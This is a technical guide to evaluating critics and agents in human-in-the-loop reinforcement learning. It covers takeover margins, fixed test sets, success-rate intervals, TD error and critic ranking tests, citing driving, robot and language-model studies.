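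*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed set to compare critics on a task in which a robot arm routes two cable branches into their slots. The set is one successful autonomous run of 57 steps from late in training. The researchers scored its states and actions with critics saved at different times, both for their full method and for a version without *value shaping*, which stops the critic from undervaluing actions that worked in successful human demonstrations. After about five minutes of training, the full method's values differed from the recorded return by 0.136 on average, and the reduced version's by 0.648. By 45 to 55 minutes, the full method's values followed the return closely, while the reduced version still undervalued much of the early part of the run. In separate tests, the full method's final agent succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts and the reduced version's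 in 46.7 per cent.

This comparison is more informative than two batch averages, but Luo and colleagues chose a single successful run, so it can't show whether either critic also gave high values to runs that failed. The recorded return also came from a late, skilled agent. After five minutes of training, the agent might well have failed from the same starting state, so a low value could have been a fair prediction for that agent even though it was far from the recorded return.

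A useful set of states should include the first steps of takeovers, ordinary driving by the agent, ordinary driving by the human, and the last few seconds before crashes in test drives, with a separate curve for each. A few hundred states are enough for a start. The developer should also keep some takeovers out of the replay buffer and check for a positive margin on them, which would show that the preference carries over to similar situations. The critic trains directly on the labels in the buffer, so a positive margin on those takeovers may only show that it has memorised them. Takeovers are scarce, so setting aside even one in ten takes useful data away from training.

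Fixed sets also go out of date. States saved in the first ten minutes mostly show a beginner's mistakes, and a later agent may never reach them. It helps to save checkpoints during training and rescore them all on states collected near the end, as Luo and colleagues did. The early set is available during training, and the late set covers situations the finished agent will meet. The two sets need separate curves because merging them would bring back the problem of a changing mix of states.

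Even on a fixed set, the value of a human action depends partly on what the actor would do next. With an exact fit, the stored margin lies between 1.0 and 2.0, as derived earlier. A rise from 1.0 towards 2.0 is a mildly encouraging sign that the actor has learned to continue as the human did.

### When the margin closes

Developers often hope to see the value of the agent's action catch up with the value of the human's action. This happens when the agent has learned the human's action, but also when the critic no longer separates good actions from bad ones. The invented values below are for one takeover state from a fixed set.

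| Situation | Human action | Overridden agent action | Action the actor proposes now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| The agent has learned the human's action | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| The critic no longer separates the actions | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The current margin falls from 1.0 to 0 in both of the later situations, so a program that logs only this margin produces the same curve whether the agent has learned or the critic has failed. Only the overridden action distinguishes the two. The stored margin is 1.8 when the agent has learned and 0 when the critic has failed.

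A second check is the distance between the human action and the actor's current action, measured in steering and acceleration. If the current margin has closed because the agent learned from the human, the two actions should be close together. If they are far apart, either the critic rates two different solutions equally or it has stopped responding to the difference. The stored margin again helps to distinguish these cases. Late in training, however, the agent may already agree with the supervisor at the moment of a takeover. The overridden action is then almost the same as the human one, so their labels cancel out and the stored margin is small even if the critic is working properly. The developer should leave such pairs out of the average.

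The current margin can also become negative because the agent has found a better action than the human's. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared actions in about 40,000 takeover steps using their reference critic, which was trained on task success rather than takeover labels. It scored the final policy's actions at least as high as the human's. The policy and the human both had success rates of roughly 70 to 80 per cent, so Teegavarapu and colleagues suggest that the two often solved the task in different ways, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right.

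In the same study, the reference critic, which had no preference labels, rated the human action above the robot's overridden action in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections. If a critic trained on success gives a negative stored margin in a third of takeovers, it may therefore be correctly showing that the human's help was imperfect, whereas in Proxy Value Propagation the same result would mean that the critic had failed to fit its labels.

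However, a negative current margin may mean that the actor has found an action the critic overrates, not a better one. The action's value and its distance from the human's action would look the same in both cases, so the developer has to let the agent act alone to tell them apart.

### Common curve shapes

The table below gives two interpretations of each common curve shape. The rows for flat lines and sudden drops are based on how the losses and buffers work, not on published curves.

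| Shape | Harmless reading | Harmful reading | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise and level off | The critic has fitted its targets, and the agent has learned to act on them | The values have reached the limit set by the labels while the agent still fails | Test the agent alone at the start of the plateau and again later |
| Runaway growth | The target allows large values, and the critic is still approaching them | The critic is learning from its own overestimates | Compare the maximum with the highest value the target allows, then compare values with recorded returns |
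| Closing margin | The agent now proposes the human's action or an equally good one | The critic no longer separates the two actions | Look at the stored margin and the distance between the actions on the fixed set, then test the agent alone if the actions differ |
| Flat line | The values have settled, or rises in some states cancel falls in others | The critic receives no useful labels, or a fault stops it from learning | Plot each group of states separately, then train a copy of the critic on a few takeovers |
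| Sudden drop | The batches contain different states, for example after a change of route or supervisor | The critic has lost something it had learned | See whether the fixed set also drops, then test the checkpoints from before and after |

Growth in a value estimate has to be judged against the critic's training target, because the same number can be normal for one method and impossible for another. A value of 60 is plausible for a critic that receives a reward of 1 for every step without a takeover, since its limit is 100. With labels of +1 and −1, a value of 60 means something has gone wrong. A rise within the permitted range can also mislead. On a block-insertion task, Liu and colleagues recorded rapidly rising target values for HIL-SERL, which they attribute to the robot's mistakes before takeovers receiving credit they didn't deserve.

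A developer can investigate a flat line in a few minutes by copying the critic and training the copy on the labels of about a hundred takeover steps, with the TD loss switched off. The values of the human actions should move towards 1 and those of the overridden actions towards −1, except where the two actions are nearly identical. If the values don't move, the fault is probably in the code or the stored data. For example, the program may have saved the human action in both places. If the values do separate, the critic can learn from the labels, and the developer can then check how many takeovers the main run has collected and how often its batches include them.

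The fixed set helps narrow down the cause of a sudden drop. If the batch average falls but the fixed-set average does not, the states in the batches have changed and the network may be fine. If both fall, the curves for the separate groups show which kinds of states are affected. A drop only in the group for pulling away from a standstill would fit the forgetting that Peng and colleagues saw when agent data far outnumbered a few seconds of demonstration. A drop in every group is more likely to come from a change that affects the whole critic, such as a different learning rate or an incorrectly loaded checkpoint.

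## Measure the agent's quality without human help

Several of the checks above end with letting the agent act alone. The success rate and takeover rate recorded during supervised training depend on both the agent and the supervisor, so neither measures the quality of the agent alone.

Suppose an agent can complete 60 per cent of its drives alone, and the supervisor rescues nine in ten of the rest. The recorded success rate is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9, or 96 per cent. If the agent improves until it can complete 80 per cent alone, the recorded rate rises only to 98 per cent.

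Ranking agents by their crashes during training can put them in the wrong order. When Peng and colleagues trained agents in MetaDrive with different controls, the human and the agent together crashed 12 times in 40,000 steps with the steering wheel and about 77 times with the keyboard. In tests without a human, the agent trained with the wheel crashed 1.54 times per drive, and the one trained with the keyboard 0.90 times. The takeover rate was also misleading in their experiment without TD learning. The human drove for 34 per cent of the training steps, compared with 37 per cent under the full method, yet the agent completed only about a quarter as many test drives.

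The takeover rate is more useful when the same people supervise the same task throughout. In *I3L*, Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026) ran four rounds in which operators corrected robots on eight manipulation tasks and the robots were retrained on the corrections. The time under human control per episode fell by 72 per cent, and success without help rose by 68 percentage points on average. The falling takeover rate was a sign that the robots were improving, but nobody could have predicted the final success rate from it.

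### A bound on the team's mistakes

In an appendix, Peng and colleagues prove an upper limit on undesired actions during training. An action is undesired if it goes against the human's intention, which covers much more than crashes. If S is the expected number of undesired actions, discounted in the same way as rewards, then

S ≤ (κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

- κ (kappa) is the highest probability, at any step, that the agent proposes an undesired action and the human lets it through.
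- ε (epsilon) is the highest probability that the human's own action is undesired.
- ψ (psi) is the takeover rate.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor.

In the proof, an undesired action reaches the car either because the human missed the agent's mistake, with probability at most κ, or because the human was driving and made a mistake, with probability at most εψ. Summing over the discounted steps multiplies the total, κ + εψ, by 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

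With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, ψ = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the limit is (0.01 + 0.006)/0.01 = 1.6. The discount weights add up to 100, so this corresponds to 1.6 undesired actions per 100 steps, or about one every six seconds in MetaDrive.

The formula does not include the agent's own error rate. Suppose the human misses mistakes on exactly 1 per cent of steps. If the agent's proposal was also undesired at every step under takeover, the agent errs on 31 per cent of steps, and S without the human would be about 31 in the same states. If every takeover was unnecessary, S without the human would be about 1. The bound is 1.6 in both cases. S could exceed 31 if the agent acted alone, because it would also reach states that the human had kept it out of.

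The bound can improve while the agent stays the same. A more vigilant supervisor might halve κ to 0.005 and raise the takeover rate to 0.5, which would lower the bound to 1.5. The term εψ is also valid only if the human's error rate stays below ε during takeovers. Someone who errs on 2 per cent of ordinary steps may err far more often after taking the wheel just before a crash.

### When people take over

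Teegavarapu and colleagues' study of eight supervisors suggests that corrections are worse than demonstrations by the same kind of person. It covers 24 training runs and about 2,000 episodes, and all the participants had experience of controlling robots remotely. Each action's score is the number of steps to the goal after taking it, divided by the number after the best available action, with both inferred from the reference value function. The best action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot was further from success at the end than when the human took control. An ε estimated from demonstrations would therefore be too low.

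The robot's action was about as close in quality to the best available action at takeovers as at other times. The stalled progress described earlier predicted takeovers much better.

Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor on this finding. It becomes more likely to take over when the reference value has dropped by more than 0.158 over nine steps. To test it, they had four people supervise six learning algorithms on two tasks and ranked the algorithms by final success rate. The simulated supervisor produced the same ranking. A supervisor that reacts to single bad actions and one that takes over at random matched the real users less closely.

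Two random orderings of six algorithms have a 1 in 720 chance of matching, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. But this is only one ranking, and it did not include Proxy Value Propagation. The model is also poor at predicting individual takeovers. On held-out data, it flagged 61 per cent of the steps at which people intervened, but only 17.5 per cent of its flags were correct.

Some of this unpredictability comes from people's inconsistency. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, showed two operators 100 videos of robot failures from 52 manipulation tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would have taken over. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13 per cent differed by over 100 frames, or more than 3.3 seconds. The robot did the same thing at each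 viewing, so the variation came entirely from the operators. They may be more consistent with a live robot, where a late takeover has consequences.

When people intervene also depends on their experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched identical recorded runs of a robot exploring four simulated tunnels. Each person could intervene once per run by giving the robot a new waypoint. The 11 novices intervened significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and 5 experienced users, who gave the robot more time to free itself.

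Small differences in timing have a large effect on the takeover rate. In the earlier example of a 25-second drive, the supervisor held the wheel for two seconds, or 8 per cent of the drive. If the supervisor had taken over one second earlier and handed back at the same moment, the rate would have been 12 per cent with no change in the agent.

### Run the test

A test of the agent alone needs a few decisions in advance.

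1. Save a checkpoint and freeze it. The networks must not learn during the test, and the agent should act without the random noise that some algorithms add for exploration.
2. Write down what counts as success, including the time limit.
3. Choose starting conditions that the agent has not trained on, and use the same set for every checkpoint.
4. Allow no takeovers. If someone has to stop a real robot for safety, count the episode as a failure.
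5. Repeat the whole training with several *seeds*, the numbers that start a program's random choices, and test each resulting agent.

A high success rate doesn't rule out frequent crashes. The agent that Peng and colleagues trained with a steering wheel reached its destination in 81 per cent of test drives but averaged more than one crash per drive, which was possible because a crash did not end the episode. In their later simulations for PVP4Real, the mobile-robot version of the method, they also counted the drives that ended in a collision. Success rates from the two set-ups therefore aren't comparable, even though both use MetaDrive. Logging crashes, departures from the road and timeouts separately is safest.

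Testing an agent from new starting conditions shows whether it has learned the task or only the training scenes. The MetaDrive and Grand Theft Auto V experiments used separate test scenes, but the CARLA experiments trained and tested agents in the same town, so the 73 per cent success rate in CARLA is weaker evidence of general driving skill than the 86 per cent in MetaDrive. The PVP4Real tests on real robots included following a person through a sharp turn that nobody had demonstrated in training. The four-legged robot succeeded in all 20 attempts, while one trained only by copying demonstrations failed in all 20.

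The people running a test can also influence its result, for instance by placing an object a little more favourably for the newer checkpoint. According to the review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a team at the Toyota Research Institute tests its robot policies in random order, without telling the operators which policy is running. A developer comparing two checkpoints can do the same with a colleague's help.

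### Put an interval on the success rate

Suppose the agent succeeds in 18 of 20 test episodes. The usual textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), runs from 0.77 to 1.03, which is impossible for a success rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends the Wilson interval or an exact method for rates near 0 or 1. With p for the observed rate, n for the number of episodes and z = 1.96, the 95 per cent Wilson interval is

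(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 successes in 20, this gives (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or about 0.70 to 0.97. An agent with a true success rate of 75 per cent would get 18 or more successes in about one such test in eleven. Even with 20 successes in 20, the lower end of the interval is only 0.84.

Comparing two agents takes even more episodes. Teegavarapu and colleagues had a two-armed robot pour coffee beans, and report 70 per cent success for their own algorithm and 30 per cent for the best alternative, from ten episodes each. The Wilson intervals listed in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) are 40 to 89 per cent for seven successes out of ten and 11 to 60 per cent for three. These intervals overlap, so the coffee result alone is weak evidence. The result on their other two-armed task, 50 per cent against 0 per cent over 30 episodes, is much more convincing.

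*Physical AI* calculates that distinguishing a success rate of 0.6 from one of 0.7 takes about 356 independent episodes per agent, for a test at the 5 per cent level with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, advises at least 100 episodes per task for differences smaller than 10 percentage points. With 100 episodes, a single agent's success rate can be estimated to within about 10 points, but a comparison of two agents with 100 episodes each will often miss a difference of that size.

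All these calculations assume independent episodes. If a robot starts each attempt from wherever the last one left the objects, one early mistake can spoil several attempts in a row. In that case, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for factory robots, advises treating a whole run of attempts as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence between attempts. Resetting the scene fully between episodes mostly avoids the problem.

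### Episodes and training runs

A Wilson interval describes one trained agent. If the developer ran the same training again, the new agent's quality could differ by much more than the interval covers. In MetaDrive, Peng and colleagues trained the standard algorithm SAC with five seeds and got an average success rate of 0.82, with a standard deviation of 0.18 between runs. Chance in 100 test episodes would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.04.

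It is then better to spread a fixed number of test episodes over more training runs. If the true success rates of the runs have a standard deviation of 0.18, four runs with 100 episodes each give an average with a standard error of about 0.092. Eight runs with 50 episodes each reduce it to 0.066. But with a human supervisor, every additional run requires another session of someone's time, which is why Peng and colleagues repeated the human-in-the-loop experiments fewer times than the others.

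The "±" in a results table may leave out this variation. Luo and colleagues tested each final ReF-HIL agent in three batches of 20 episodes and, according to their table note, report the spread between batches. The agent scored 91.7 ± 2.9 per cent on a plug-insertion task, or 55 successes in 60, which gives a Wilson interval of 82 to 96 per cent. It scored 100 ± 0 per cent on a block-pushing task, but 60 successes in 60 are still compatible with a true rate of 94 per cent. When they removed value shaping on the cable task, success fell from 95 to 46.7 per cent. That drop is far too large to be chance in the test episodes, but these tests don't show whether a second training run would produce the same drop.

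### Test protocols in recent work

The table below shows how several of these studies tested their agents. The last column gives the 95 per cent Wilson interval for one agent with an observed success rate of 90 per cent, to make the sample sizes comparable.

| Study and setting | Test without human help | What repeats or spread cover | Interval at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, PVP4Real in simulation | 100 episodes after every 200 training steps, in separate scenes | 8 training runs | 0.83–0.94 |
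| Peng and colleagues, PVP4Real on real robots | 20 trials per sub-task | No spread given | 0.70–0.97 |
| Luo and colleagues, ReF-HIL on a real robot | 60 episodes with the final agent | 3 batches of 20 | 0.80–0.95 |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, one-armed real robot | 10 to 20 episodes per checkpoint, from fixed starting conditions | Chance in a single test | 0.60–0.98 or 0.70–0.97 |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues, simulated supervisor | 100 episodes per checkpoint | 3 training runs | 0.83–0.94 |
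| Ai and colleagues, real robots | 25 episodes with the last checkpoint | Chance in a single test | 0.72–0.97 |
| Ai and colleagues, simulation | 250 episodes with the last checkpoint | 5 test seeds of 50 episodes | 0.86–0.93 |
| Zhang and colleagues, simulation | 100 episodes at each test | 3 training runs | 0.83–0.94 |

The PVP4Real simulations have the most thorough protocol, with 200 tests and 20,000 test drives over the 40,000 steps of each training run. That much testing is practical only in a simulator. In the I3L study, an episode takes about 83 seconds on average across four of the real-robot tasks. At that pace, 25 episodes take about 35 minutes and 100 episodes take more than two hours, not counting the time to reset the scene.

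A reasonable compromise on a real robot is to run about 20 episodes at a few checkpoints chosen in advance, and 100 or more at the one that matters most. Using the last checkpoint, as Ai and colleagues did, avoids the bias of reporting the best of many noisy tests.

Between tests, the training episodes can provide a rough estimate of the agent's quality. Zhang and colleagues measured success on their real robots over the last ten training episodes and counted every episode with a takeover as a failure. Some of those episodes might have succeeded without help, so this method tends to underestimate the agent, especially when the supervisor is impatient. Ten episodes are also a very small sample, and the agent keeps changing during them.

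Luo and colleagues plotted a similar figure over 20 episodes and then ran separate tests. On plug insertion, the training figure reached 90 per cent after about 41 minutes, close to the 91.7 per cent in the final test. People had stopped taking over by the end of that training, so its last episodes were close to a test. The estimate is least reliable early in training, when people step in often.

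### What a simulated supervisor can replace

A simulated supervisor is a program that takes over from the agent during training. It makes many training runs practical and follows the same rule in each, so a developer can compare algorithms without differences between human supervisors affecting the results. The agent still acts alone in the test.

The usefulness of such a comparison depends on the rule for when the simulated supervisor takes over. In the PVP4Real simulations, the supervisor was a driving agent trained for 20 million steps that succeeded in about 80 per cent of drives. It took over whenever its own policy gave the learner's action a probability below 0.05. This rule is applied to one action at a time, whereas the people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues reacted to stalled progress. Switching between simulated supervisors in that study changed the ranking of the algorithms.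 HG-DAgger, which copies the human's corrections, did better with a supervisor that responds to single bad actions, and HIL-SERL did better with random takeovers.

The quality of the simulated corrections also matters. Most of the algorithms in that study reached a high success rate with a flawless expert but got worse with weaker ones. With the flawless expert, copying the corrections worked about as well as any other method, so a perfect simulated supervisor favours methods that trust the human completely. Teegavarapu and colleagues simulated corrections using a half-trained agent with a success rate of roughly 50 to 70 per cent.

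Some studies replace the human in only part of their role. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a person decided when to intervene and a trained expert supplied the actions. This setup keeps the irregular timing of real takeovers but removes clumsy steering and differences between control devices. It is better suited to studying timing than to predicting how an agent will turn out with ordinary users.

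A simulator can also show what would have happened without a takeover, which a real session cannot. Jiang and colleagues ran their tunnel simulation forward after each intervention and compared the area the robot explored with the area it explored when left alone. A developer can do the same with a driving agent by copying the state at the moment of a takeover and letting the agent continue from there. The share of copies that end in failure estimates the share of takeovers that were necessary, and so how much the takeover rate reflects the agent's mistakes rather than the supervisor's caution.

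Experiments with a simulated supervisor may rank algorithms correctly but still give the wrong success rates, so an agent trained with real people needs its own test.

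## Test whether the values track that quality

With success rates for several checkpoints, a developer can test whether the value estimates track agent quality. A critic can pass one of the tests below and fail another, so it helps to treat them separately. In the table, Q(s, a) is the critic's output, G is the agent's return from that step onward when it acts alone, and d is the difference between a checkpoint's rank by value and its rank by success rate.

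| Question | Measure | Result by chance | Does it apply to Proxy Value Propagation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration: do the values match the returns? | Average of Q(s, a) − G, and average of its absolute size | No fixed level | No, there is no return to match |
| Checkpoints: do better agents have higher values? | Spearman correlation, 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) for n checkpoints | 0 | Yes |
| Actions: does the best action in a state have the highest value? | Share of states in which it does | 1/k for k actions | Yes, if something other than the critic decides which action is best |
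| Episodes: do successful episodes have higher values than failed ones? | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher value, with ties counted as half | 0.5 | Yes, but the order may be reversed |

### Calibration needs a return

Calibration has no meaning for the critic in Proxy Value Propagation. The method uses no reward, so every episode has a return of 0, whether the car arrives or crashes. Value minus return therefore equals the value, and only a critic that outputs 0 everywhere would count as calibrated. MetaDrive's own reward can't be used instead, because nothing in the loss connects the values to it.

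RLIF's critic does predict a return, in which each takeover carries a penalty of 1. But takeovers happen only when a supervisor is present, so the test can show how well the critic predicts that supervisor's takeovers, not how well the agent drives alone.

For a critic trained on the task's own reward, calibration is meaningful if the test episodes come from the agent saved with that critic. But a single return is a noisy estimate of the correct value. If the agent succeeds half the time from some state and γ is 1, the correct value is 0.5, but every return is 0 or 1, so even a perfect critic is off by 0.5 each time. Averaging the returns from repeated attempts at the same state reduces the standard error to about 0.11 with 20 attempts and 0.03 with 256. This requires restarting from a saved state, which a simulator can do but a real robot usually can't.

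The developer needs both averages in the table because the signed average shows whether the values are too high or too low overall, while the absolute average shows how far off they typically are. For example, errors of +0.4 and −0.4 have a signed average of 0 but an absolute average of 0.4.

Luo and colleagues' comparison of saved critics on the cable-routing task was a calibration test. It was possible because their reward function rewards success and subtracts a small penalty at each step. After about five minutes of training, the critic trained without value shaping was roughly right near the end of the run but far too low earlier, while the full method's critic was too high in places.

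The single run Luo and colleagues used succeeded, and was faster than any of the 20 human demonstrations the robot started with. On a successful run, a critic can have a low error even if it gives every state the same value. With a reward of 1 for success and γ = 0.99, the return rises from 0.57 at the start of a 57-step success to 1 at the end. A critic that outputs 0.75 in every state would be off by only 0.11 on average. (Luo and colleagues used a different reward, so this figure isn't directly comparable with theirs.) On a failed run with a return of 0, the same critic would be off by 0.75. A calibration test therefore needs failed runs as well as successful ones.

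### A small TD error does not mean accurate values

Training already produces a TD error at every update, so a developer may be tempted to use it as a measure of accuracy that needs no test episodes. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) explains why this fails. The *value error* is the critic's output minus the agent's true expected return. When neither the task nor the agent has any randomness, the size of the TD error is the size of

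value error now − γ × value error at the next step

Two value errors with the same sign therefore largely cancel. If a critic overrates everything by 100 and γ is 0.99, the TD error is 100 − 99 = 1 at every step. If another critic's errors are randomly +1 or −1, its TD error is 0.01 half the time and 1.99 the other half. The average is still 1, even though the second critic is a hundred times more accurate. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for this γ, an average TD error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

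When the buffer is missing data, a critic can have zero TD error and still be wrong. Suppose the reward is always 0, so every true value is 0, and the discount factor is 0.99. The buffer contains a step from state A to state B but nothing that happened after B. A critic that outputs 0.99 in A and 1.00 in B has a TD error of 0, although both values are wrong. Takeovers regularly leave such gaps, because the buffer never records where an overridden action would have led.

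Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on simulated robots by comparing a critic trained to minimise the TD error directly with one trained the usual way, using a target network. For a humanoid robot, with data in which half the actions were random, the direct method had a mean squared TD error of 0.07 and the usual method had one of 484. But the direct method's values were off by 63 per cent of the average true value, compared with only 10 per cent for the usual method.

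The TD error is even less informative for Proxy Value Propagation. Because the method drops the reward, a critic that outputs 0 for every action has a TD loss of 0, and only the labels keep training from converging to that critic.

The TD error still has some use within a single run. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it correlated strongly with value error when they looked at one algorithm at a time and used the agent's own data. A sudden rise is worth investigating, but a lower TD error doesn't justify preferring one method's critic to another's.

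### Rank the checkpoints

Suppose a developer saves five checkpoints, scores the same fixed set of states with each critic, and tests each agent alone.

| Checkpoint | Mean value | Success rate | Rank by value | Rank by success | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 5 | 2 | 9 |

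The squared rank differences add up to 14, so the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 × 14 / (5 × 24) = 0.30. For the first three checkpoints it is 1, so a developer who stopped testing after the third would conclude that the values track quality perfectly. If they then continued training and kept the checkpoint with the highest value, they would get an agent that succeeds 40 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent.

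In this example, the value rises at every checkpoint, so ranking checkpoints by value gives the same order as ranking them by training time. Training time thus has the same correlation with success as the value does, 0.30 overall and 1 over the first three checkpoints. A high correlation within one run may therefore show only that agents tend to improve and values tend to rise early in training.

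Looking at changes between checkpoints is a stricter test. Here the value rose by 0.15, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.18, while the success rate changed by +0.25, +0.20, −0.05 and −0.30. The largest rise in value came with the largest drop in success. Comparing several training runs of the same method at the same step is better still, because training time can't explain differences between them.

With only five checkpoints, a high correlation can also arise by chance. Two random orderings of five have a correlation of 0.30 or more about a third of the time, and of 0.9 or more one time in 24. A developer who logs five quantities for each of four groups of states has 20 curves to choose from. If the curves were independent and unrelated to success, there would be a 57 per cent chance that at least one reached 0.9. The developer should therefore choose the curve before seeing the test results.

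Noise in the success rates can also change the correlation. With 20 test episodes per checkpoint, the third and fourth agents differ by a single success, and swapping their ranks would raise the correlation from 0.30 to 0.40.

Ranks don't depend on the scale of the values, so the test works unchanged for Proxy Value Propagation. The correlation could be negative for this method, because the exact values are near 0 during faultless driving far from any takeover. If it were negative in every run, the value curve would still be informative, because falling values would indicate that the agent is improving.

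### Rank the actions in one state

An actor that maximises a critic depends on how the critic ranks actions. Takeovers kept out of the buffer can test whether that ranking matches the supervisor's choices. A separate question is whether the critic ranks actions that actually work above those that don't, which researchers have studied most closely in language models.

In that work, a model solves a mathematics problem step by step. The state is the problem plus the text so far, and an action adds more text. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will finish it correctly. Researchers can estimate this probability by restarting the model from that point hundreds of times and counting the correct answers. The critics come from PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. They score states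 rather than actions, but adding a given step to the text so far always produces the same new text, so the value of the new text is also the value of the step.

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) ran 256 continuations from each step to get reference values for a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of the critic's values within 0.05 of the reference rose to 65 per cent during training. This standard is slightly too strict because the reference values contain sampling noise. When the true value is 0.5, even a perfect critic would fall outside that margin about 11 per cent of the time. The critic did much worse at ranking steps. For most of training, it picked the best of five possible next steps from the same state little more often than chance.

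A standard health check did not reveal the problem. *Explained variance* measures how much of the variation in the true values v the critic's predictions v̂ capture, where v̄ is the mean of the true values:

explained variance = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

Kazemnejad and colleagues report explained variance of 0.7 to 0.9, which normally indicates a well-trained critic. But a critic can score this high and still rank steps poorly. Suppose half the problems are easy, with an average value of 0.9, and half are hard, with an average of 0.1. Within each problem, the values of the possible steps have a standard deviation of 0.1. The variance is then 0.16 between problems and 0.01 within them. A critic that recognises only whether a problem is easy has an explained variance of 0.16/0.17, or 0.94, even though it can't tell one step from another. A driving critic could likewise score high by recognising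 only whether traffic is light.

Average error has a similar weakness. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on one collection of mathematics problems and measured its mean squared error on several collections. The error was 0.067 on problems from the training collection and 0.052 on AIME 2024, a much harder set. The model rarely solves the AIME problems, so most true values are close to 0 and easy to predict. That probably explains the lower error, rather than the critic understanding the harder problems better.

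Shan and colleagues therefore tested ranking separately. They sampled two, four or eight possible next segments and checked how often the critic gave the best one the highest value. They compared a standard critic with one that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. The corrected columns below show (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Candidates | Chance | Standard critic | Reasoning critic | Standard, corrected | Reasoning, corrected |
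|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.604 | 0.711 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.388 | 0.492 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Both critics are better than chance but leave a lot of room for improvement. A larger network did not help the standard critic. Shan and colleagues trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the values of one fixed model, using ten seeds for each size. The average errors were similar at every size but varied sharply between seeds. A developer who tests one critic therefore can't assume that a retrained copy would do as well.

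*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest case of an agent improving while its critic ranks badly. At each of five checkpoints, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 64 problems. The researchers stopped each solution at nine points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length, and ran 128 continuations from each. They checked whether the critic's value and the share of correct continuations moved in the same direction from one point to the next. Guessing would be right half the time. The standard critic was right 50.3 per cent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 per cent at the last. In one example, the model wrongly concluded that an equation had only one solution, and the share of correct continuations fell by 0.992 while the critic's value rose by 0.036.

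Over the full training, this model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.1 to 37.5 per cent. It could improve because each step's learning signal in these experiments was the final outcome minus the critic's value, so a correct answer still counted in favour of the steps that led to it, even when the critic misjudged them. The language-model results are good evidence that critics can rank badly while appearing to work well. But in Proxy Value Propagation the actor learns only by maximising the critic's output, so these results probably understate the harm a bad critic would do to a driving agent.

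Better critics also helped the language models. Wang and colleagues built a critic that adds up the change in value at each position instead of predicting each value separately. It judged the direction of change correctly 4 to 7 percentage points more often over the last four checkpoints, and the model trained with it scored 45.9 per cent. Kazemnejad and colleagues dropped the critic and averaged nine sampled continuations per step. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took, despite the extra sampling.

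A developer with a driving simulator can run the same kind of test. From a saved state, the program forces one of several actions, lets the agent drive on alone, and repeats this many times for each action. But a tenth of a second of steering rarely changes the outcome. If one action leads to success 50 per cent of the time and another 52 per cent, each needs about 5,000 attempts before the difference is twice its standard error. Language models have the same problem, since most reasoning steps barely affect the chance of a correct answer. It makes sense to hold each action for about half a second and to choose states shortly before takeovers or crashes, when the choice of action matters more.

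### Tell successes from failures

A developer who can't restart the simulator can still use ordinary test episodes. Suppose three successful episodes have values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 at a given point, and two failed ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The success has the higher value in four of the six success–failure pairs, so the score is 0.67.

All the values should come from the same moment, for example five seconds into each drive. Just before a crash, even a poor critic may assign a low value because the car is already leaving the road. Starting conditions can also inflate the score, because a critic that assigns higher values to empty roads will rate most successful drives above failed ones, even if its values don't depend on the driving. Comparing only episodes from the same starting scene avoids this.

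For Proxy Value Propagation, the score may fall below 0.5 because the values can be higher near the edge of the road than during faultless driving. A score of 0.2 separates successes from failures as well as 0.8 does, once the developer knows that lower values indicate success. The developer should determine the direction of this relationship on one set of episodes and confirm it on another.

Telling successful attempts from failed ones is easier than ranking the intermediate states. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran several tests on the same PPO critic, using 256 continuations per state as the reference. It compared this critic with one that also received two other attempts by the same model at the same problem, usually one correct and one incorrect, and labelled accordingly.

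| Test | Standard critic | Critic with labelled attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error near the end of a solution | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Success rated above failure, near the end | 78% | 94% |
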